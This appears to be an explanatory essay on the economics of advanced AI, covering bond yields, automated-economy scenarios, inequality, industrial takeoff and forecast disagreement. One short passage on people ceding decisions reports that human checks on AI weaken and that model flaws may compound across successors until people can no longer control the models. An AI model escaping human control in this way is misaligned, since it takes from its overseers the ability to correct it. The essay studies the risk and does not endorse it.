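The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.34 per cent at the start of October 2026, the highest since 2002. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), the real yield was 2.91 per cent on 2 December, up from 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. If changed beliefs about AI explained the whole of this rise, it would imply a roughly one in eight chance of extreme abundance or extinction within ten years. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) rated the real rate as only "mild evidence" of a transformation.

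But other changes could also have raised yields. ING strategists attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and ranked inflation and government deficits as bigger causes, as reported in The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). In a Haver Analytics model, the growing supply of government debt accounts for most of the rise in underlying real rates across ten rich economies since 2013. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay less extra for the safety of US debt, which raises its yield even if growth expectations haven't changed.

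AI can also raise rates even if nobody expects an explosion, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, found that this investment was pushing US rates up, but that weaker housing investment was offsetting the effect for now.

Market movements in the autumn did not settle the matter. On 15 October the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points on fears about AI, despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation, according to Yardeni (2026) in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. Three weeks later, AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026) concludes in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that deficits, not AI, explain why yields are high. However, one week is little evidence, and the prospect of tighter rules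 for data centres need not change investors' expectations of growth in the 2030s.

Commentators have used AI to explain both falling and rising bond yields. In February, Dolan's *Bonds swept up in leap of faith on AI productivity* linked falling yields to hopes that AI would raise productivity and allow interest-rate cuts. In May, a Reuters column used AI investment and productivity to explain rising yields.

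Comparing different bonds can rule out some explanations. The gap between the ordinary and the inflation-linked ten-year yield was 2.16 points in early December, so investors did not seem to expect very high inflation over the decade. Inflation could still matter through the Federal Reserve. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that investors fully expected it to raise interest rates on 9 December. The two-year yield was 4.86 per cent and the ten-year yield 5.07, which implies an average of about 5.1 per cent for years three to ten. That figure should be much higher if investors were confident that growth would explode in the early 2030s.

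One advantage of interest rates over GDP is that they change daily and nobody revises them afterwards. But deficits or central banks can cause a rise of 1 or 2 percentage points. A jump in real rates to 10 per cent would be harder to explain that way, particularly if it also happened in countries with sound public finances and the cost of insuring against government default stayed low. Even then, investors could be expecting extinction rather than growth. And if the gains from AI are unequal enough, an explosion might come without such a jump.

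## How might an economy be organised if human labour stopped being competitive?

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in a June 2026 essay for Anthropic that a self-improving AI model could come to dominate the economy as it spreads. They added that nobody has good intuitions for such a world, because people and the tools they built drive today's economy. Anthropic, their employer, gains if investors expect AI to become extremely powerful, so the essay is weak evidence that any model will dominate. They are probably right about the intuitions, since no economy has ever run without human workers.

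Economists and forecasters have described several forms such an economy could take, which can overlap or follow one another. For example, companies with almost no staff could give way to full automation, and a single state could own the whole automated economy.

| Structure | Who owns the machines | What is scarce | Who buys the output | What people live on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with few staff | Shareholders | Human judgement | Households and other companies | Wages, dividends, benefits | Speculation, plus formal models of demand |
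| Full automation, owned by people | Mostly those who start rich | Machines | Owners, partly to build more machines | Capital income, gifts, taxes on capital | Formal growth models |
| Self-building industry | Companies or states | Energy, heavy equipment | Mostly other factories | The output nobody reinvests | Formal calculation |
| One dominant developer or state | That developer or state | Access to the best AI | The owner and its chosen customers | Whatever the owner or the state grants | Speculation |
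| Copyable minds | Investors, including some of the minds | Hardware, energy, land | The minds themselves and investors | Earlier investments | Formal core, speculative details |
| AI systems make the decisions | People in law, perhaps AI systems in practice | Human ability to check decisions | AI systems, for people or for themselves | Income that AI systems manage | Speculation |

### Companies with very few staff

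Favaro and Clark think the models of 2026 increasingly let a company of 100 people do the work of 1,000. They expect 100 people to do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000, if AI keeps improving but people still choose the goals and judge the results. Shareholders would still own such a company, and it would be short mainly of human judgement. At Anthropic, code review became a bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code, and employees now have far more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue.

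If every company worked this way, a country with 100 million workers could produce today's output with 1 million. Output would have to grow a hundredfold to keep everyone in the same kind of job. Otherwise most people would have to move into work that AI cannot do, with the mixed effects on wages described earlier, or live on income other than wages.

The figures are a developer's guesses and do not come from a model. This structure also needs an odd combination of abilities: AI can carry out almost any plan but is poor at choosing one. The structure might last only a few years if AI also learned to choose well, but it could last a long time if the law required a person to answer for each decision.

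### Does automation destroy the demand it needs?

When companies replace their workers, other companies lose customers. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay that unsettled investors in February, describes how this could unfold in a fictional memo from June 2028, presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen by 38 per cent. Companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI. The workers then spend less, and companies with falling sales lay off more people and buy more AI. Because machines buy no consumer goods, the economy produces "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates.

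One company in the scenario cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. The workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of it, and the other $15 million goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices. Total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the workers would have.

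*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, argues that output cannot surge while total demand collapses, because everything an economy produces is by definition consumed, invested, bought by the government or exported. Owners of capital spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend and invest. A lasting slump would require AI to spread much faster, replace nearly all labour and face no shortage of computing power, while governments did nothing and investors found little to invest in.

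The accounting identity is correct and rules out Ghost GDP, but it also held throughout the Great Depression, so it does not rule out a slump. Output itself can fall. If goods do not sell, the national accounts record them as investment in inventories, and companies soon make fewer of them.

Suppose, for example, that an economy produces $100 of goods. Workers earn $60 and spend all of it, while owners earn $40, spend half and invest $20. Automation then cuts the labour share to 40 per cent. At the old level of output, workers would spend $40 and owners $30, so investment would have to rise to $30 for everything to be sold. If it stays at $20, companies sell only $90 of goods and cut production, which reduces incomes and spending again. Output eventually settles at about $67, even though the economy could produce at least as much as before.

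Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model this mechanism formally in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, workers spend all their wages, and owners save more of their income as they get richer. If the central bank and the government do nothing, automation can cause a slump with high unemployment. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same automation causes a boom, first in investment and later in workers' consumption too.

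In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the central bank faces two difficulties. At first, automation reduces demand for workers, so keeping them employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. Later, workers may spend so little that only a negative interest rate would maintain full employment, though Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump. They suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would make workers cheaper to employ and give them more to spend.

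The ten-year US government bond yield was still about 5 per cent in early December 2026, whereas in Citrini Research's scenario it starts falling from 4.3 per cent that autumn. The Federal Reserve therefore had plenty of room to cut interest rates if demand weakened. Investment was also continuing. In February, Citadel Securities estimated AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2 per cent of US GDP.

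Companies might still automate too much for their own good. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give an example in which AI does a $100 job for $30, saving the employer $70. The displaced worker replaces $30 of the lost wage and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If 100 equal companies share the market, the one that automated the job bears only 35 cents of that loss. In this example, companies automate about twice as much as would maximise their joint profits, even if they all foresee the problem.

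A tax equal to the lost sales would correct this in the model. A universal basic income would help the workers but leave the incentive unchanged. However, production never falls in the basic version, because lower spending only lowers prices and customers get the same goods for less money. The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that relaxing this assumption doesn't remove the problem. The model is reasonable evidence that automation could disappoint shareholders, but weaker evidence that it would wreck the economy.

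Citrini Research makes a stronger case about who gains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*, describes the "Engels pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose but wages stagnated. That output still found buyers, so an economy can grow for a long period without much benefit to workers and without a collapse in demand.

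### An automated economy owned by people

If machines can do nearly all work, most income goes to whoever owns them. Labour's share of income tends to zero in Restrepo's model. The same happens in every standard model of automation and growth once automation is advanced enough, according to *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

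The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but would be right if robots could replace human workers. In the past, capital needed workers to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. If robots could use the extra hammers, returns would no longer fall in this way, and wealth would become ever more concentrated.

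The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of wealth earned the same return, the figure for income would also rise to 0.75. No country has recorded a figure for income above 0.63, the level in South Africa in 2014.

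Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise even further, because poorer people tend to own assets that would gain less. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly ordinary houses, which contribute nothing to making robots or computers. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares at all. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

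Small differences in saving and returns would then compound. Suppose one family earns 20 per cent a year on its wealth and spends 2 per cent of it, while another earns 15 per cent and spends 5 per cent. After 30 years, the first family's wealth has grown 143-fold and the second's 17-fold. If the first family started out ten times as rich, it is now 82 times as rich. Today a talented child from the poorer family could catch up by earning a high salary or founding a company, but that would no longer work if AI did those jobs better.

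Poor countries would also lose their means of catching up with rich ones. They have grown quickly by importing equipment for workers who had too little of it, but this would no longer help if the equipment needed no workers. Natural resources would be a weak substitute, since they earn only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

However, a small share of a very large economy can be a good income. If output per person were ten times today's and capital earned 95 per cent of it, a 10 per cent tax on capital income, shared equally, would give each person about 95 per cent of today's average output per person. Trammell and Patel think that such redistribution could be easier to justify than now, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from working hard.

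Collecting the tax could be harder because higher returns would let investors shift their capital between countries faster. Suppose an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a return of 5 per cent, but in less than a year at a return of 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel therefore want governments to coordinate a progressive tax on capital worldwide, though they are only modestly hopeful that this will happen.

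Land cannot move abroad to avoid tax, but a tax on natural resources could raise at most about 5 per cent of income, which Trammell and Patel consider too little to limit inequality. In an economy with ten times today's output, though, 5 per cent would still pay everyone half of today's average income, so preventing poverty would be much easier than preventing extreme inequality.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht doubts that capital would keep earning enough for the labour share to vanish. Its return would have to exceed both depreciation and the reward that savers demand, however much capital had accumulated. The return could fall short if land were scarce, or if progress were rapid, because each new generation of chips makes the previous one less valuable. A computer that loses half its value in a year must earn 50 per cent of its starting value that year before its owner makes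 any profit.

This is a good argument against assuming that every owner of machines gets rich. It matters less for the division between labour and capital, since someone whose computer becomes obsolete buys another computer rather than hiring a person. Trammell and Patel also expect faster depreciation, but they conclude that it makes capital easier to move to another country, because owners can build the replacement there.

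### Industry that builds itself

How fast such an economy could grow depends on how quickly its machines can build more machines. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* (2026) estimates this from official American data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Steel mills need ore and electricity, machine makers need steel, and the mills need machines. These data, together with how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, determine the fastest rate at which the whole system can expand if it reinvests all its output. This is called the von Neumann growth rate.

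Robots and computers then have to replace people, and other industries must produce these machines. The article assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and does work worth $30 an hour, or about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Enough computing power to replace more than a hundred workers pays for itself in about a week, although estimates of how much computing power matches a human brain differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

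The economy in this calculation doubles in about 15 months if factories keep their present hours, and in under 11 months if they run day and night. If robots and computing cost nothing, the 15 months would fall only to 14. Labour therefore hardly limits growth, which depends on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

The calculation also allows for some likely obstacles:

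- Worse ore would slow growth slightly.
- Oil is a bigger problem, because building a fourfold larger economy with present methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Solar or nuclear power could replace it, at the cost of slower growth.
- Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up, since a half-finished factory produces nothing. Large factories usually take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days.

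Consumption also slows growth, and the Ramsey rule introduced earlier gives the amount. With machines that can reproduce at 79 per cent a year, a discount rate of 1 per cent and θ equal to two, the economy grows at (79 − 1)/2, or 39 per cent a year, and doubles in a little under two years. People then consume about half of its output.

These are maximum rates for an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry. Today's economy has too many restaurants and too few machine-tool factories to grow this fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates that the transition would take several years, because utilities grow most slowly, even though machinery and metals double within months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Better methods could raise the maximum growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*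 puts the fastest possible doubling time at four to eight months.

The arithmetic is a strong argument against the idea that raw materials or building times alone would keep growth near 2 per cent. It is less useful as a forecast, because the data describe factories that people run and expand slowly, and the calculation assumes engineers have already built robots that can do every physical job. One reader objected that chip production might not expand nearly as fast as the rest, however much money went into it. The tables also omit permits and local opposition. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses a path that begins with AI directing human workers and ends with factories that place individual atoms and might double every week, though that last stage is informed speculation.

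Fast growth would not require people to buy a car every other day, because factories would mainly buy machines, metal and power from one another. But an economy that doubled every two years and consumed half its output would still offer people 32 times as many goods after ten years. They might well decide they had enough and let growth slow down.

Rivalry could keep countries from limiting their industrial expansion. If one country stopped expanding, a rival that continued would be 32 times its size after a decade and could use much of the extra industry to make weapons. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about the series, discusses why competition makes restraint unstable. Most of the output of machine industry could therefore go into further expansion or an arms race, even if people depended on that industry for their income.

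### One winner or many competitors

Self-improvement could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose two AI developers are six months apart. If capabilities double every year, the leader's models are 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every month, the leader's are 64 times as capable. The leader keeps this advantage only while rivals cannot speed up by copying its models or methods.

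Competition from open models limits what the owner of the best model can charge, even if the open models are less efficient. Suppose the best model does a job with $1 of computing power, a free open model needs $10, and a person would cost $300. The owner of the best model cannot charge more than $10. If open models stay reasonably close, customers receive most of the gains from AI, although they still need an income to benefit from the low prices.

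In Citrini Research's scenario, cheap AI breaks up concentrated profits in food delivery, even though owners of computing power grow rich. Dozens of companies use AI to build delivery apps, which pass 90 to 95 per cent of the fee to the driver. Customers' AI assistants compare all the apps for each order, so the established companies no longer benefit from people opening their apps out of habit.

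A company whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's could stop selling access to its best model. It might earn more by using the model to design drugs and chips itself than by selling access to customers who would design them. The gains would then go to its shareholders, unless a government taxed or seized the company. If a state owned the model, people's incomes would depend on political decisions.

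A state could also become dominant through industrial growth. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and doubles its output every two years, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year. It would produce more than all other countries combined after three and a half years. A country that started with 2 per cent of world output and grew as fast would need about 12 years. Trammell and Patel worry that such a country could become a tax haven that nobody was strong enough to punish.

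Autocracies may have an advantage in such a race, a possibility discussed in Forethought's interview with Trammell, *Will automation cause runaway inequality?* One reason could be that they can hold down consumption. At the growth rates above, an economy that reinvests everything grows about 52-fold in five years, while one that consumes half its output grows sevenfold. Democracies could respond by investing more, but their voters would have to accept a smaller share of the gains.

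Nobody has a formal model that settles whether self-improvement leads to one winner. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, list the concentration of economic power in a few companies or countries as an open research question. The answer depends largely on how quickly methods leak compared with how quickly the leader improves, and self-improvement could speed up both.

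### Minds that can be copied

The economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which competition is as strong as it can be. In his scenario, scientists can scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The resulting "em", short for emulation, thinks and works like the original person, and anyone with the hardware can run another copy.

If workers are brain emulations, or ems, that can be copied, competition pushes wages down to the cost of running a copy. Suppose hardware, energy and cooling cost $2 an hour, and an em lawyer earns $20. Running one more copy of the lawyer makes a profit of $18 an hour, so people keep adding copies until pay falls close to $2. Population growth also held down pay before the Industrial Revolution, but more slowly, because new workers took twenty years to grow up. If better hardware reduces the cost to $1, wages fall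 to about $1 too.

Wages hold steady in Restrepo's model because the value of a unit of computing power stays the same as more is added. In Hanson's model, manufacturers add hardware until renting it out brings in barely more than it cost to make.

The ems would spend their wages on hardware, energy and other necessities, so Citrini Research's remark that machines buy nothing would not apply to them. Hardware, power and cooling would be scarce, and so would land in the dense cities where ems could communicate without delay.

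Humans cannot live on $2 an hour, so they live on their investments. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so. At that rate, $1,000 invested in a broad range of assets would grow to about $4 million in a year. Modest savings would make someone rich, provided the investments kept pace with the economy and the law continued to protect them. Someone with no savings would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

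The wage result follows from ordinary economics if copying is cheap, many owners compete and the law doesn't limit the number of copies. A single developer that controlled all the copies could run fewer of them and keep the price of their labour high. The book's account of how ems would live and govern themselves is much more speculative than the wage result. Hanson also published a formal growth model of machine intelligence in 2001. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* lists that model among the studies consistent with its own doubling time of about a year.

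Nobody has emulated a human brain. AI has advanced by training models on data, though a trained model is as easy to copy as an emulation would be. If it can do a lawyer's job, the price of legal work also falls towards the cost of running the model, but the model's owner receives the $2.

### When people stop making the decisions

People could keep their property and still gradually lose control over how the economy uses it, through steps that can each look sensible. At Anthropic, for example, people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so an AI reviewer now checks every proposed change. This was a sensible decision, because the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

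Competition encourages the same choice elsewhere. If AI can prepare a decision in one hour and a manager needs nine more to approve it, a company that drops the approval can decide ten times as fast. Its competitors then have to do the same or accept being slower. Consumers might delegate too. In Citrini Research's scenario, AI assistants shop according to each person's preferences without waiting to be asked.

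Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, but they can read the accounts and replace a manager who fails. If only another AI system can tell whether an AI manager is doing well, that check becomes much weaker. An understanding of what the economy is doing would then be scarcer than any material input. Favaro and Clark raise the worse possibility that small flaws in today's models grow as each model builds its successor, until people can no longer control the models.

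Workers might lose their political influence along with their economic influence. According to one theory of democracy, industrialisation forced elites to share power because they needed workers, who could organise and strike. Robots would end that need. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which may stay widely distributed. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people once got from their work and now have to maintain deliberately. Their hope is reasonable, but they admit that an army of robots could make revolutions much easier to suppress.

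If people lost political power too, they would live on whatever the AI systems, or the few people in charge of them, left them. In the discussion of self-building industry, one reader imagined landing on an alien planet and covering it with automated factories. The factories could keep growing even if the native animals bought nothing. If the animals' land held useful resources, the newcomers could trade with them, trick them or push them out.

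In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objects that Trammell and Patel's forecast implicitly assumes the world will go on supporting human life. The forecast also assumes that courts and police will continue to protect the machines' owners when machines do all the work. Growth models take property rights as given, so they don't estimate how likely people are to keep them.

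## Why are forecasts of growth, wages and returns so unreliable?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of about 400. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add 0.07 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity in the near term. Others, including Tom Davidson, have discussed economic growth of around 30 per cent a year, about 28 points above the usual rate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and reports a survey in which the typical expert's answer falls between them, much closer to Acemoglu's.

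### Small differences near a threshold

The growth law for AI software accounts for some of this. Here β is the net figure, which allows for the extra AI researchers that better software provides, so growth speeds up if β is negative. If software starts at a level of one and grows at an initial rate g, then its level after t years is

S = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Suppose g is 1.1 a year, a rate that would triple S every year if it stayed constant. Small differences in β then give these gains:

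| | β = −0.1 | β = 0 | β = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 12-fold | 9-fold | 7-fold |
| After 5 years | 2,900-fold | 245-fold | 80-fold |
| After 9 years | 10^20-fold | 20,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

The explosive case reaches infinity about a month after the end of the ninth year. Nobody should take 10^20 literally, but a forecaster has very little evidence for choosing between these values of β. If λ is one, they correspond to returns to research effort, r, of 1.11 and 0.91, and three of the four published ranges for r given earlier include both.

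In ordinary growth economics, the same uncertainty about β hardly matters. If g is 0.02, the explosive case takes 500 years to reach infinity. After nine years, total growth is 19.9 per cent with β at −0.1 and 19.5 per cent with β at +0.1. Even after 50 years, annual growth is 2.2 per cent in the first case and 1.8 per cent in the second, a smaller gap than that between American growth rates before and after 1973. When β is close to zero, its sign is therefore hard to infer from historical growth data, and economists had little practical reason to care about it until something grew as fast as AI.

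### Parameters outside the observed range

It is also unclear whether extra AI researchers would achieve much without extra computers for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using the past behaviour of AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If researchers' work and computing power are substitutes, software progress can explode when r is above one, which they think is possible. If the two are complements, a fixed stock of computers eventually limits research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as they accumulate, which they consider fairly implausible.

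Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and Whitfill and Wu estimated how strongly the companies responded. They fitted two models:

- In one, research depends on the amount of computing power. The elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so computing power and researchers are strong substitutes.
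- In the other, research depends on the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

A made-up example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a company responds by using 380 times as much of it per employee. Its spending has shifted heavily towards computing, as if computers were replacing researchers. But suppose the largest models also need 1,000 times as much computing power as before. A full-size experiment is then 100 times more expensive relative to pay, and the company runs only about 0.4 times as many per employee. Spending far more on fewer experiments per employee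 is how companies treat an input they cannot replace.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption keeps one of the two inputs, the number of large experiments, constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first model has somewhat better data, but allowing for the size of the largest models reverses its result, which should not happen if the model were right. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and some of the salaries come from job adverts.

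Even with better records, we would not know what millions of virtual researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. On Epoch AI's podcast, Philip Trammell compared a surge in research effort to sending engineers to improve an assembly line. More engineers make faster progress, but there is a limit to what any number of them can do in five minutes. The standard growth law has no such limit. But the law could also be too pessimistic, because AI might work as a few very large minds instead of many small ones, which would avoid much of the trouble people have in dividing up a big project.

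Even the finding that ideas are getting harder to find has a rival explanation. Trammell mentioned recent work in which James Bessen and a co-author argue that research spending adds less to productivity than it used to because companies increasingly use it to displace one another's products. Someone who wins the race to build an online shop can become a billionaire, although customers would have done nearly as well with the runner-up. Trammell was not sure that this explanation is right. If it is, the usual estimates of β partly measure competition and could be misleading about AI systems that a company uses to improve its own algorithms.

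### What GDP can miss

Two forecasters could agree on everything AI will do and still disagree about GDP. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing power grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about 94 per cent a year, so each dollar bought 16 times as much as it had a year earlier. Together, these changes increased the output of AI models about 39-fold a year.

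Real GDP weights the growth of each product by its share of spending. Suppose AI services account for 1 per cent of spending, and their quantity then rises tenfold while their price falls by 95 per cent. Their share drops to about 0.5 per cent, so the next tenfold increase counts for only half as much. This is partly correct, because extra units of something very cheap are usually not worth much. But measured growth will be too low if statisticians underestimate the fall in price. Korinek and McKelvey note that official statisticians treat quality-adjusted falls of even 20 to 30 per cent a year as unusual.

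Much AI output is an input to other products. When a law firm pays for AI, the payment does not count separately in GDP. GDP rises only if clients get more or better legal work and the statistics record the improvement. If all the measured improvement in AI had passed into final products, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present these figures as an upper bound, because a model that does better on tests does not necessarily do more valuable work. They do not claim that current GDP figures are far wrong.

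Economists had similar worries about computers and the internet, and concluded that the errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey accept this but think AI could be different because it may replace workers, while earlier technologies needed people to use them. Once AI competes mainly with human wages instead of with last year's AI, its price could stop falling so fast. Growth that had barely shown up in GDP might then appear there quite suddenly.

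GDP can also miss the value of **free services**. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* gives the example of WhatsApp, which lowered GDP by replacing paid text messages but left consumers better off. Researchers value free or cheap AI tools by asking people how much money they would want to give them up for a month. From such answers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the benefit to American users, beyond what they pay, at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. An earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was about 14 times the American revenue that four large companies earned from generative AI that year.

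These benefits are large compared with AI revenue but small compared with the economy. The increase in the year to July 2026 was worth about 0.2 per cent of GDP, and much of the total comes from a minority of users who value the tools very highly. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) found that counting free content, such as media paid for by advertising, adds only 0.04 percentage points a year to average American growth between 1929 and 1995, though it has made more difference recently. So GDP is probably not missing explosive growth by leaving out free services.

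**New products** are a harder problem, which better data would not solve. Trammell's example is an economy that produces only horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles real GDP, so with enough horses its GDP would exceed that of the modern United States. But no number of horses could give anyone what a middle-class American has today. In Trammell's words, "real GDP is not a quantity". A forecast of 30 per cent annual growth does not show whether that growth would consist of many more of today's goods or of cures for most diseases.

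### Reactions to the forecast

Economic forecasts can also change what happens. Investors who expect AI to produce fast growth pay for more data centres, which makes fast growth more likely. Voters who expect it to destroy most office jobs may demand restrictions that save some of them. Inaction also has effects, and Korinek and McKelvey warn that a finance ministry relying on conventional data would be unprepared for a collapse in wage tax revenue.

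Policy could affect labour force participation about as much as the speed of AI progress does. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect 61.5 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 59.3 per cent if it is rapid, a difference of 2.2 points. They also expect that paying every adult $1,000 a month would lower participation by about 2 points, and that guaranteeing everyone a job would raise it by 1 or 2. A job guarantee was supported by 14 per cent of the economists and 57 per cent of the public. A forecast of employment under rapid AI progress therefore depends partly on which policies are adopted.

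Some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, although economists put the chance of one by the end of 2026 below 1 per cent. It is hard to know how much such expectations influenced the respondents' other answers.

### Tracing the gaps between forecasts

Acemoglu's estimate is now mostly of historical interest because it reflects his view of how companies would use the AI of 2024. He judged that most of the tasks exposed to AI were of low value or that AI could not yet do them reliably, so the total savings across the economy were small. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also writing in 2024, started from a study of what GPT-4 could do with additional software. They estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure, mainly because they thought companies could profitably hand more tasks to AI.

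*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, varies a different assumption: whether AI can replace people or only assist them. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, and growth averages about 0.2 percentage points above its normal rate. In "Agent World", AI can replace both workers and researchers, and more computing power provides more AI workers and researchers. Agent World grows 3.8 points a year faster on average. The median difference is 2.6 points, because growth becomes explosive in some simulations and raises the average. By 2045, Agent World's economy is three to four times as large, depending on which of the study's figures one uses.

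Sytsma defines Tool World as an economy that human population growth holds back, so the result follows partly from the definition. The more useful finding is that the inputs that matter most are how much computing power it takes to run one AI worker and how much the economy invests in computing power. If AI systems make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, Agent World's advantage in 2045 is at least 25 points. Sytsma also assumes that advanced AI is safe and that neither policy nor transition costs interfere.

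Karger and colleagues carried out their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost than a person. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The median forecasts of annual GDP growth were:

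| Group | 2045–49, all things considered | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Over 20 years, output doubles if it grows at 3.5 per cent a year and increases 190-fold if it grows at 30 per cent. Doubts about AI's abilities cannot explain much of this gap, since the rapid scenario already assumes most of the abilities that forecasts of explosive growth require. The economists expected companies to take decades to adopt AI, as they had with electricity and computers, and also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Forecasts of 30 per cent growth assume that machines replace human labour almost everywhere and that the extra output pays for more machines. Ege Erdil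 and Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if AI that can broadly replace workers is developed.

The economists expected larger effects on the division of income. With rapid progress in AI, their median forecast was that the labour share would fall from 55.5 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2050, while AI experts expected 40 per cent. Yet the economists expected unemployment of only 6 per cent, because they thought many people would leave the labour force.

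Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagree mainly about economics and not about AI, the opposite of what Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025. Disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario accounted for 16 per cent of the spread in economists' forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. A related survey in February 2026 had a similar result. Its respondents thought rapid AI progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

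This conclusion is probably too strong. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it treats disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also covers everything from AI that barely meets the description to AI far beyond it. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn answers towards them. Finally, Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts but ended up with 121, so people with extreme views about AI may be missing.

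### Scenarios instead of forecasts

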